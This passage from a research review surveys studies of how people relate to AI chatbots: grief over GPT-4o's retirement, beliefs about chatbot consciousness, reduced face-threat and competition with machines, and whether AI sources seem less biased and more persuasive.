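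Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest for eight months and collected 61,846 posts. Most gave no reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those that did, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. This was the most common type of reason, but 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its responses, and 29% mentioned users' rights. The relationship category is too broad to count people who saw an individual in GPT-4o, since someone can find a service supportive without seeing an individual in it.

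Both studies looked only at people who joined a public campaign, and Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. Lai warns that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. The posts are good evidence that some users treated the model as a unique individual, but they can't show how common this was among ChatGPT users.

Users who see an individual in their companion also disagree about what has to survive for it to remain that individual. Rui's user tied him to GPT-4o. But *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users of companion forums on Reddit often separated the companion from the technology that ran it. Jaime Banks had seen both attitudes when the Soulmate app shut down. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others mourned a death.

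Keeping the chat history may not be enough to make a system seem like the same individual. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) distinguishes between what a system preserves, what evidence of continuity reaches the user, and whether the user judges it to be the same individual. De Freitas and colleagues cite research on human identity in which people treated changes in someone's morals or personality as more disruptive than a loss of memories. An AI companion that remembers a user's birthday but has turned cold might therefore seem less like the same individual than one that has stayed warm but forgotten it.

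Users called GPT-4o's successors cold and soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint on several generations of GPT models and found that empathy was not what had changed. Users may have been reacting to a change in style, or simply to the loss of a manner they were used to.

### Belief, pretence and figures of speech

Grief for an AI character doesn't prove that a person believes the character exists, since people also cry over characters in novels. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who had played a prince in a chat app, with an AI knight who protected him. He deleted the app because it was taking over his life, and felt broken afterwards. "I know she was just lines of code," he wrote, but he said his emotions had been real. If he meant what he wrote, he mourned the knight without believing that she existed.

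Peters distinguishes ten attitudes a person might have when they say a chatbot is conscious, ordered roughly from least to most committed.

| Attitude | What the speaker is doing |
|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | Making the claim for gain, while ready to take it back |
| Conformist affirmation | Giving the answer that seems to be expected |
| Allegiance affirmation | Showing loyalty to a group |
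| Imaginative affirmation | Playing along, as with a fictional character |
| Acceptance | Acting as if it were true without judging that it is, perhaps as a precaution |
| In-between belief | Sincerely claiming to believe it, while other reactions point the other way |
| Unbiased belief | Believing it but remaining open to contrary evidence |
| Biased belief | Believing it and explaining contrary evidence away |
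| Non-bizarre delusion | Holding to it rigidly, against strong evidence and at a cost to daily life |
| Bizarre delusion | Making it part of something fantastical, such as the belief that the chatbot is a god |

Peters's example of strategic pretence is the company that owns Replika, which advertises a companion that cares but states on a help page that Replika is not sentient. The man with the knight was probably playing along. A post under #keep4o might express belief or show loyalty to the campaign. These differences matter for persuasion because a believer might have reason to suspect that the chatbot has a stake in an argument, while someone who is only playing along does not.

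Surveys rarely separate these attitudes. In the preliminary study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of people rated the chatbot as conscious after talking to it for about four minutes. When asked what had made it seem human or not human, about a third mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% its speed, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. This suggests that many rated it as conscious only because they were asked about consciousness. But people also seldom mention consciousness when they explain why a friend seems human, so leaving it out doesn't show that the ratings were insincere.

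Peters considers some of these attributions harmless. A person who plays along holds no false belief. A first-time user who knows nothing about AI might reasonably form a sincere belief that a chatbot is conscious because it converses like a human, just as people infer consciousness in each other, and give up the belief after learning more.

Peters also defends some irrational beliefs, using the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of "epistemic innocence". An irrational belief is innocent if it significantly helps the person know or understand things, and if no available belief that is less irrational would bring the same benefit. Peters gives the example of an isolated person who feels understood by a chatbot and so keeps telling it about their life, which might help them hold on to their memories and their sense of who they are. Giving up the belief might be more than they could bear. People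 who believe only because it is more entertaining, or who know how the technology works and profit from the belief, have no such excuse.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that nothing less irrational would give users the same benefit. Peters cites evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, and that users who rated companions as more conscious also reported more social benefits. Neither finding shows that the belief produced the benefit, and Peters accepts that the belief may not always be needed. The man with the knight said that the app had given him peace and comfort, though he knew that she was code. If other lonely users can get the same comfort by playing along without believing, their belief isn't innocent by Bortolotti's standard.

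The defence is plausible for people who could not make do with pretence, perhaps because they need to think that somebody really understands them. A researcher would have to test this by comparing believers with people who play along. The belief could still do harm, because a user who thinks that a companion loves them may neglect friends, and a company can alter or withdraw the companion at any time. Peters acknowledges that the harms of a delusion may far exceed its benefits, so calling a belief innocent is not a reason to encourage it.

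### Is it projection?

Writers often say that people "project" human qualities onto AI. Freire and colleagues use the word when they introduce anthropomorphism, although their fuller definition covers attributions "whether or not such capacities are warranted". Saying that people project a self onto a chatbot implies that the self comes from them and that the chatbot has none. "Attribute" is more neutral, since people can attribute pain to a friend and be right. "See" suggests that the chatbot does have a self, because people ordinarily see only what is there.

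Some writers think it is a mistake to see a self in a language model. Capraro argues that similar language doesn't prove similar mental processes, since a language model learns statistical patterns in text while a human speaker has a body, needs and something to lose. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes an experiment in which people judge a system's consciousness under different conditions, including one that removes its first-person pronouns. If their judgements change sharply when only the wording changes, they must be responding to the wording.

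Such a result would show that people's judgements are unreliable, but the system could still have a self. Observers might also rate a human patient's pain differently depending on whether the patient complained, and the pain would be just as real. An argument that language models lack a self has to be based on how the models work.

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, treats a chatbot as playing a character. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrate this with a guessing game. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the user asks questions to identify it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had not chosen one at the start, whereas a person playing honestly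 would have.

On this view, users can say that the character wants or believes something, much as they would of Hamlet, but they are mistaken if they attribute the character's wants to the system performing it. The system can also switch characters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes AI agents that lost the instructions defining their personas. Some kept conversing sensibly but, when asked who was speaking, identified themselves as Claude, the underlying model's default character. A user who never asked might have assumed that the original persona was still speaking. The study covers one family of models and one software setup, so other systems may behave differently.

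In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers asks what a user's conversation partner is. It might be the model, which talks to millions of people at once, a particular copy running on a computer, or something that exists only through a single conversation. Chalmers uses "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" for states that we can infer from a system's behaviour, as we infer beliefs and desires, whether or not the system is conscious. These terms let us ask what a chatbot is trying to achieve in an argument without first deciding whether it is conscious.

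The answer to Chalmers's question also affects what it would mean for users to be right. Rui could not have been GPT-4o itself, since other people were talking to the same model and had never heard of him. His user also didn't see him as only a name and a history that could move to GPT-5. If Rui was anyone, he was one model's part in one person's conversations, and he could end even if the chat history and the company's copy of the model survived.

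## Do people feel less competition and embarrassment with a machine?

People who see a chatbot as a companion, as Rui's user did, might also care what it thinks of them. But many people who argue with a chatbot don't feel that attachment, and they may find it easier to back down because they don't expect it to think less of them.

This explanation assumes that people feel less embarrassed or competitive with a machine, and that these feelings keep them from conceding to a person. Most of the evidence concerns the first assumption.

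Sociologists and linguists use "face" to mean the positive image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. A face threat is something in a conversation that goes against a person's wish to be approved of or to decide freely. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who asks Mary how old the king of France is. France has no king, so Mary can correct Peter only by pointing out his mistake, which threatens his face. If she makes up an age instead, she protects his face but leaves him believing that France has a king.

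Reactance is the tendency to get irritated and think of counterarguments when someone seems to be trying to restrict one's freedom to choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966. A smoker whose doctor orders him to quit may start listing reasons to smoke, even if the doctor didn't embarrass him. Machines might therefore cause less embarrassment than people do and still provoke reactance. For example, drivers get annoyed when a car beeps until they fasten their seat belts, even though they don't believe the car is judging them.

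People's goals in an argument also matter. Someone arguing to learn can welcome the other side's good points, which someone arguing to win treats as losses. In *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity* (2017), Matthew Fisher, Joshua Knobe and colleagues had people with opposing political views argue online, either to win or to learn. Those who argued to win were more likely to say afterwards that the question had one objectively correct answer. If people don't feel they are competing with a chatbot, they may be more likely to argue to learn.

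### Talking to a virtual interviewer

The best-known evidence that people feel less judged by a machine predates language models. For *It’s Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults to talk with a virtual human, an animated interviewer that asked about matters such as how well they slept. The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated, and others that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose what it said. In both groups, either a person or a program might control the interviewer, so the experiment separated the effect of what participants were told from the effect of who or what was in control.

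People who believed the interviewer was automated scored 16.5 on a questionnaire about fear of being judged, compared with 18.6 for those who believed a person was operating it. They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to look good to others (56.3 compared with 59.8). Whether a person or a program was really in control made no significant difference to either score.

The effect on fear was probably smaller than the reported d of 0.75, because the paper's averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. Gratch and colleagues also left out roughly four in ten of the people they recruited, including those who hadn't believed what they were told about the interviewer. Excluding people for this reason can make randomly assigned groups less comparable.

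Lucas and colleagues also reported that people disclosed more to an interviewer they thought was automated. According to USC Today, participants were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

However, the two stories differed in who was watching as well as in who was asking the questions. One participant who had heard the puppet story complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The complaint could reflect a wish for privacy and have little to do with machines. If so, people may be as reluctant to concede to a chatbot as to a person when their colleagues can see the screen.

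### Unfair offers

Economists have often used the ultimatum game to compare people's reactions to humans and computers. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. People often reject a small share, even though it is better than nothing. If accepting a bad deal is partly humiliating because another person has imposed it, people should accept more bad deals from computers.

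Early experiments gave this idea some support. In *Money talks*, 28 people rejected human offers almost twice as often as computer offers. In *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, 51 people rejected more unfair offers from humans than from computers. But *There's Something about a Fair Split* found only a small difference between responses to unfair offers that human proposers chose and responses to those that a computer chose in their place. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* added a player with no say in the outcome and found almost no difference overall.

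Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) tested whether people respond differently to an AI in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*. The proposer kept 90 cents of a dollar and offered 10, according to Whitehead's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*. PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally* reports that 49.2% accepted the offer when they thought it came from an AI, compared with 37.5% when they thought it came from a person. The table gives these figures as rejections for comparison with the earlier ones.

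| Experiment | Offers | Rejected from humans | Rejected from computers or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Money talks* | Fair and unfair | 34% | 18% |
| *There's Something about a Fair Split* | Unfair only | 33.2% | 30.5% |
| *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* | Fair and unfair, three players | 48% | 47% |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues | 10 cents out of a dollar | 62.5% | 50.8% |

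Other experiments found no such leniency towards machines. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues report in *Ultimatum Bargaining* that players generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites two studies in which people were harsher on machines. In one, by Dvorak and colleagues, people demanded a larger share before accepting an offer from a language model. In the other, by Borthakur and colleagues, people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than the same offers from a human.

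Part of the disagreement may come from who gets the money. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that in Dvorak's experiments, with more than 3,000 people, an algorithm took over choices that affected other people's earnings. Ozkes and colleagues found that players were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. People may resist an unfair offer more if they think someone is using the machine to exploit them.

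People may accept more offers from a machine for reasons other than pride. Vijayakumar and colleagues asked a separate sample to rate how a typical AI and a typical person make decisions, from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33. The belief that AI relies on reason statistically accounted for the higher acceptance rate in the game, which suggests that people were matching what they took to be a rational opponent. Rejecting an offer is also a way to punish a greedy proposer, and people may see little point in punishing a computer.

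### Auctions and lost jobs

Auctions give more direct evidence about the wish to win. In *The Value of Victory* (2008), Wouter van den Bos and colleagues had people bid against other people or against computers. Against people, they tended to bid so high that winning could lose them money. Against computers, they bid closer to the most profitable strategy. The researchers concluded that people value beating another person in a way they don't value beating a computer. If so, people might also hold out longer in an argument with a person to avoid losing.

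Losing a job to someone can also feel like losing a contest. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people generally preferred that workers be replaced by other humans, but tended to prefer a robot when they imagined losing their own job. Being replaced by a robot seemed more threatening to their economic future, but it was less threatening to their view of themselves, perhaps because people don't compare themselves with robots.

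None of these studies concerns argument. People revealed facts about themselves in the interviews, gave up money or tried to keep it in the games and auctions, and imagined a loss in the job study. These situations resemble an argument because giving way may hurt a person's pride, but nobody gave the participants reasons to change a belief. The studies also didn't measure how embarrassed or competitive people feel while arguing, although a study of a COVID-19 chatbot did.

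### Pressure from a group and from an AI

A study of moral judgement comes closer to testing argument. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often went along with a group that gave plainly wrong answers. In this version, 165 people in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Before answering 12 of them, most participants heard answers that went against common moral views.

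Some participants joined a video call with six actors who posed as participants and all gave the same answer. Others heard answers from what they believed was an AI, though these were recordings in a synthetic voice. One of these groups heard only the answers, while another also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as that an option would preserve more lives. A control group answered without any influence. Participants in the other groups said their answer aloud and then entered it on an individual form.

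The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did, while the AI that gave only answers influenced them less. On a measure where lower scores mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 for the human group, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without reasons. The first two did not differ significantly, but each condition had only about 40 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

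The paper's description of this measure is also confusing. It counts closeness to a set of reference answers as conformity, but those answers came from the control group, which faced no pressure. The scripted answers were meant to contradict the control group's, so the researchers may have reversed the reference answers before measuring closeness.

The difference between what people said and what they wrote doesn't depend on this measure. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. Many people apparently told the group what it wanted to hear while keeping their own view, but felt no need to do this with the AI.

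Interviews with some participants support this explanation. One person from the human group spoke of "fear of judgement" and "some kind of social punishment". A participant who had heard the AI's answers without reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Others in that group called it "a soulless machine" or suggested that it needed more training. Those who heard reasons were more respectful, and some used the AI as a guide. One said the decision had still felt like theirs, as if "there was no one beside me". The researchers used the interviews as illustrations and did not analyse them systematically, so we don't know how common each reaction was.

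Venerina and colleagues conclude that the people who heard the AI's reasons had really changed their moral judgements. This is plausible, because what participants wrote matched what they had said aloud. But they filled in the form just after speaking, and may have repeated themselves. The researchers didn't check whether the new opinions lasted. The actors also outnumbered the AI six to one and gave no reasons, so the study can't show whether one person giving the same reasons would have had more or less influence than the AI.

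### It is also easier to ignore a machine

Social pressure makes people reluctant to admit a mistake, but it also makes them listen. The man who opposed his city's driving charge had to hear his friend out over dinner because walking off would have been rude. He could close the chatbot's window mid-sentence without offending anyone. If he kept reading, he could concede without embarrassment, but he could also dismiss a good argument without explaining why.

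So less pressure could make people either more or less likely to change their minds, and which one happens may depend on the quality of the arguments. In the moral dilemmas, people could easily dismiss an AI that only gave its answer, but a sentence or two of reasons greatly increased its influence (d = 0.80). If this holds more generally, an AI label should help persuasion most when the arguments are strong, and may hurt it when they depend on the speaker's authority or the listener's politeness.

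People may also feel less obliged to give a machine a fair share. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a US experiment in which groups of three repeatedly split 12 points, and at least two players had to agree on each split. The analysis covered 2,234 people. Humans made every decision, but the screen labelled some players as AI to their opponents, so any difference in treatment came from the label.

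When players labelled as human faced one opponent labelled as human and one labelled as AI, their first proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the first and 2.4 to the second. In groups with both labels, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than the others. They were included in the final deal less often and received less when they were included. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds, and it also appeared when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human.

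The players may have felt that an AI deserved less, or they may have expected it to settle for less. Godazgar and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. The players were bargaining rather than weighing arguments, but people who feel free to offer an AI less may also feel free to give its arguments less consideration.

### When a machine still threatens

A face threat comes from how one might look to others. People's view of themselves can also be threatened, even without an audience. Someone who discovers alone that they have misunderstood a topic for years may still feel foolish.

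Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 US workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. Some imagined asking for the help, and others imagined receiving it unasked. Participants then rated how threatened they felt, for example how much the helper made them question their competence.

| | Colleague | ChatGPT |
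|---|---|---|
| Help they had asked for | 1.83 | 2.37 |
| Help they had not asked for | 2.83 | 2.70 |

Help from ChatGPT was more threatening than a colleague's help only when people had asked for it. When they hadn't asked, the difference was small and not significant. Harari and Amir suggest that give and take between colleagues makes it easier to accept a favour, and that this doesn't carry over to AI, but they didn't test that explanation. Participants were less willing to accept help from ChatGPT than from the colleague, whether or not they had asked for it.

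A second experiment, with 571 workers, used only AI helpers. Unrequested help was again more threatening than requested help. An AI that offered to help and waited for permission was about as threatening as one that produced a draft without asking.

These findings suggest that people can feel threatened when a machine corrects them. Participants felt more threatened by ChatGPT's help than by a colleague's when they had requested it, and asking a chatbot to find the flaws in an argument is a request for help. If the chatbot volunteers a correction, it may feel about as threatening as one from a colleague. But the participants only imagined these situations, and accepting help with a presentation at work may reflect more on a person's competence than changing their mind about a city's traffic policy.

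One experiment suggests that people care less about face when they disagree with a robot than with a human. In *Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots* (Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues, 2023), 40 people answered awkward questions from a robot or a human. The main result was that they used more indirect politeness when they disagreed with the human. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite this experiment when they write that people use face-saving tactics even with robots, which have no self-image to protect, and the participants may still have softened some of their answers to the robot.

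People also speak more directly to robots when they give instructions. In *Do We Mitigate Face Threatening Acts*, German speakers assembled an IKEA shelf with either a robotic arm or another person. They more often gave the arm direct orders and used stock polite requests with it, whereas they asked a person more questions and softened their requests in subtler ways. The stock phrases could be habit rather than concern for what the robot thinks, much as Clifford Nass argued about politeness to computers.

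### Debate or discussion with an AI

If people don't mind losing to a machine, it should matter little whether the machine is set up to beat them. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared two dialogue formats among 469 US Republicans and Democrats, who argued with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Participants imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party and took the opposite side on an issue such as voting by mail.

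In the debate format, the chatbot kept trying to win and used openings such as "No offense, but". In the discussion format, it looked for common ground and asked participants to help it see what it was missing. Some participants defended their own view against the chatbot, while the others argued against their own view and the chatbot defended it.

The main outcome was how much more favourably participants rated people who shared their opinion than people who didn't. Among participants defending their own views, this gap shrank by 0.34 standard deviations after debates and 0.27 after discussions, and the formats did not differ significantly. Zhu and colleagues had expected debate to widen the gap in this group, because a hostile challenge might make people hold their position more firmly and think worse of the other side. Across both formats, these participants also moved further towards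 the other side of the issue than people who wrote an essay alone in support of their own view (d = 0.43).

The format did matter for the devil's advocates, whose ratings of the two sides moved closer together after a discussion than after a debate (d = 0.26). Empathy and support for democratic norms were also higher after a discussion, by similar amounts. These participants may have felt safer when the chatbot was cooperative, as the researchers had predicted. But the chatbot also argued hard for what participants already believed in a debate, while in a discussion it invited them to develop the opposing case. This difference in content could explain the result even if nobody felt any competition.

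Nobody in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues argued with another person, and the 58 people in the comparison groups wrote essays alone. The experiment therefore can't show whether people defending their own views tolerated an aggressive opponent because it was a machine, or test the suggestion by Salvi and colleagues that people find it easier to concede to an opponent they think isn't human. Zhu and colleagues contrast their result with earlier classroom debates between students, which gave reason to expect that people who defend their own side will become entrenched. But classmates watch a classroom debate, so students may become entrenched because of the audience, whoever their opponent is.

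## Do people think an AI has no stake, and are they more receptive for that reason?

Suppose the friend who argued for the driving charge lives on a street where it would halve the traffic. The man then has a reason besides pride to discount her arguments, because she would gain if he believed them. He might take the same points more seriously from the chatbot because it seems to have nothing to gain.

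### Why a speaker's stake matters

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how a speaker's self-interest affects his persuasiveness. Participants read the views of either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal on how much power the courts should have. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

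Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken explained such results in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Listeners look for the reason a speaker takes a position. If they know of a pressure that would push the speaker towards it, such as an audience to please, they give the arguments less weight. If the speaker goes against that pressure, they infer that the facts probably support the position.

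Eagly and her colleagues also distinguished two kinds of bias that a listener may suspect. A speaker with knowledge bias has a distorted picture of the facts, while a speaker with reporting bias is unwilling to state them honestly. A stake gives listeners a reason to suspect reporting bias. Someone who believes a chatbot has no reason to mislead could still suspect it of knowledge bias, because its developers might have trained it on one-sided text.

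An AI with no stake should be less convincing than the criminal, who gained credibility by arguing against his own interest. The AI has no interest to argue against, so it can only avoid the distrust that listeners feel toward people who stand to gain.

People may also resist simply because they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) argued that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with persuasion. For example, a customer who recognises a compliment as a sales tactic no longer takes it as sincere.

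Research on advertising broadly supports this. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) reports that most studies have found that people's knowledge about persuasion makes them more defensive and less favourable towards what marketers do, though the findings vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that people thought less of a brand when content was labelled as sponsored.

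### The machine heuristic

People may trust a machine without considering its motives. The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are objective, accurate and unbiased. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed it in 2008, when the machines in question mostly selected news rather than writing it. *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) quotes Sundar's rule that if a machine chose a story, "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias".

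Sundar drew on an experiment he had run with Clifford Nass in 2001. People rated news stories as higher in quality when they thought a computer, rather than a human editor, had selected them. But they didn't find the stories any more credible, so the experiment only partly supported the heuristic.

The heuristic combines two reasons for trust, and either can be present without the other. A broken thermometer, for example, has no stake in the temperature but is still inaccurate. A person might listen to a chatbot because it seems disinterested or because it seems to know a great deal, and only the first reason has to do with a stake.

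*FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, calls the heuristic particularly potent in that field because objectivity is a professional ideal. But people don't readily endorse the heuristic when it is put to them. In July 2023, Waddell asked 820 US adults whether a news story written by an algorithm must be objective and whether it must be free of bias. Their average answer was 2.89 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The word "must" may have lowered agreement, and people can follow a rule of thumb that they would reject if asked. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people are using the heuristic whenever they respond well to a machine.

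### The same argument from an AI and from a person

Lu and colleagues measured both perceived motives and receptiveness in their four experiments, with 2,061 participants in the published paper. The experiments varied only the stated author of a message. The messages argued against what the reader already believed, so someone in favour of vaccines, for example, read a case against vaccination.

The first two experiments were about universal healthcare. Participants rated how biased and how informative the source was, and how much it wanted to persuade them. The averages in the table come from a conference version of the paper, which reports 2,116 participants but not the endpoints of its rating scales. All the differences between ChatGPT and the human source were statistically significant.

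| Average rating | ChatGPT | Study participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Persuasive intent | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

ChatGPT's ratings were nearly the same in both experiments, so the size of its advantage depended mainly on which human source it was compared with. On persuasive intent, it scored 0.42 lower than a fellow participant and 1.28 lower than an expert. People may assume that a healthcare policy expert has chosen a side and wants to persuade others.

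People thought that ChatGPT had some intent to persuade them. Its scores for persuasive intent would be above the midpoint whether the scale ran from 1 to 7 or from 1 to 9. But the ratings didn't measure whether people thought it had a stake. Someone could think that ChatGPT was trying to persuade them because a user had told it to, and still think that it had nothing to gain.

In the third experiment, participants received a message about vaccination credited to either Google's earlier chatbot Bard or a social media influencer. They again rated the AI as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than the human source. They also reported being more receptive to the opposing position, and more willing to share the message and look for further information, when it was credited to Bard.

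In the fourth experiment, a message about gun control was attributed to either PaLM 2, a Google language model, or an advocacy group. People were again more receptive to the message, and more willing to share it, when it was attributed to the AI. They then rated someone on the other side of the issue on a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers are warmer. The average rating was 40.5 after the AI's message and 36.0 after the advocacy group's. People also credited the other side with slightly more positive traits after the AI's message (4.81 compared with 4.45). Because the experiment compared only these two labels, the AI label may have made people warmer towards their opponents, or the advocacy group label may have made them colder.

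### Is the missing motive the reason?

In Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Zakary Tormala attributes the findings to what people assume about a human opponent. He says people expect an opponent to be uninformed, biased and "simply trying to persuade us or win an argument". They don't assume the same of an AI, he says, so they are more willing to listen to it.

This fits the ratings, but two of the human sources had obvious motives. An advocacy group exists to persuade people, and many influencers earn money from their influence over followers. A message credited to a librarian might do just as well as the AI's against these two sources. The fellow participant is a fairer comparison, since a stranger in a study has little obvious reason to care what another stranger thinks. The conference version doesn't report receptiveness for that experiment, but according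 to Stanford University's account, people were also more receptive to the AI in the first two experiments.

ChatGPT's largest advantage over the fellow participant was in informativeness (0.86 points), about twice its advantage in persuasive intent. People may have been open to the AI mainly because they thought it knew more. If so, they should be just as receptive to a person they thought was equally well informed, whether or not that person had a stake.

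Lu and colleagues addressed this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a label's effect on receptiveness comes from its effect on something else. In the influencer experiment, perceived bias, informativeness and persuasive intent each helped explain the greater receptiveness to AI. But the researchers randomly assigned only the label, not people's opinions of the source, so the same statistical pattern could have arisen in other ways. Someone who found the message reasonable might have decided afterwards that its author was unbiased. The AI label might also have made people less worried about losing an argument, which could have made them both more receptive and more generous in their ratings.

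Changing the perceived motive directly is a better test. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive after a warning that it favoured the other party. This is good evidence that suspicion of bias can weaken an AI's arguments, but weaker evidence that people start out thinking AI is neutral, since a warning could also lower trust in a source they already somewhat distrusted.

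People who say they are more receptive may not have been persuaded. Lu and colleagues have only preliminary evidence of attitude change, and Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling messages as AI-generated had no significant effect on their persuasiveness. Greater openness also may not be an improvement. Tormala points out that the research doesn't address whether the information is accurate, so people might also be more open to false claims from an AI.

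### Choosing whom to ask

People often decide whom to consult before they hear any arguments, and may never hear from a source they consider biased. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* describes three studies of this choice. In the first, a nationally representative sample of 1,054 US adults preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts.

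In the second, 284 people checked political facts, with an incentive for doing well, and could consult AI or partisan advisers. They preferred the AI to advisers from the other side (d = 0.47) and even to advisers from their own side (d = 0.23). They rated all the advisers as equally competent, so a belief that AI knows more doesn't explain the preference. They apparently suspected that politics would affect even their own side's answers.

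The third study had 277 people sort shapes into categories, a task with no connection to politics. They still preferred the AI to advisers from the other political side, though only slightly (d = 0.19), and showed no preference between the AI and advisers from their own side. This supports the idea that a stake matters, because a political ally has a reason to slant the facts about politics but not about shapes. However, the two tasks also differed in other ways and involved different people. A stake also can't easily explain why people avoided political opponents when sorting shapes, and they may have done so just because they disliked them.

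The researchers also used a computational model to study how people reached these choices. The model assumes that people gather evidence about each option until they have enough to choose. The results suggested that people had no initial leaning towards AI, but gathered more evidence against the partisan advisers as they deliberated. Laura Globig, who studies how people seek information from AI, interprets the preference for AI over allies as a sign that people are aware of potential human biases.

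People don't prefer AI advisers for every kind of question. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants who had to choose before reading the advice preferred AI advice in only 27.4% of ethical dilemmas. Among other participants, who could read high-quality advice and see its source, the figure was 46.8%. People may have doubted at first that an AI could give good moral advice, however neutral it was. Some people facing a dilemma about a dying parent would also want an adviser who cares how things turn out.

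### News from an AI

If people see AI as a neutral alternative to partisans, they should prefer AI news to news from outlets on the other side. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,011 US respondents. Each saw five pairs of made-up social media posts with headlines attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or an invented outlet called "AI News", which supposedly worked without human intervention. Half the respondents chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the others chose the one they would rather read.

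The researchers varied each post's topic, stated author, political slant and number of likes at the same time, and the same headline could appear under an AI or a human source. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets them estimate how much each feature affects which post people choose. If the source made no difference, a post would have a 50% chance of being chosen.

| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
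|---|---|---|
| Partisan outlet on the respondent's side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Partisan outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

Respondents trusted the AI outlet about as little as the other side's outlet. Even those who trusted AI technology in general rated the two about equally badly. Naming a human journalist instead of an AI as the author made a post 11 percentage points more likely to be chosen as trustworthy. A lack of demand for neutral news can't fully explain the low trust in the AI outlet, since respondents preferred CBS News, the neutral human outlet, to the AI one.

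Perceived competence may explain the contrast with the adviser experiments. The people checking political facts thought the AI was as competent as the human advisers. The news readers may have worried that an outlet with no human staff would make things up, and Zoizner and colleagues suggest that concerns about inaccuracy and manipulation influenced readers' choices. The researchers didn't measure how biased people thought each source was, so respondents may have considered "AI News" impartial and still not trusted it.

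Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, reviewed 30 experiments and found that readers considered news slightly less credible when they thought a machine had written it. Kim, Lee and Park's meta-analysis of 31 studies also found that news with an AI label was rated slightly less credible. But credibility depends on more than bias, since an article can seem impartial and still seem likely to contain mistakes.

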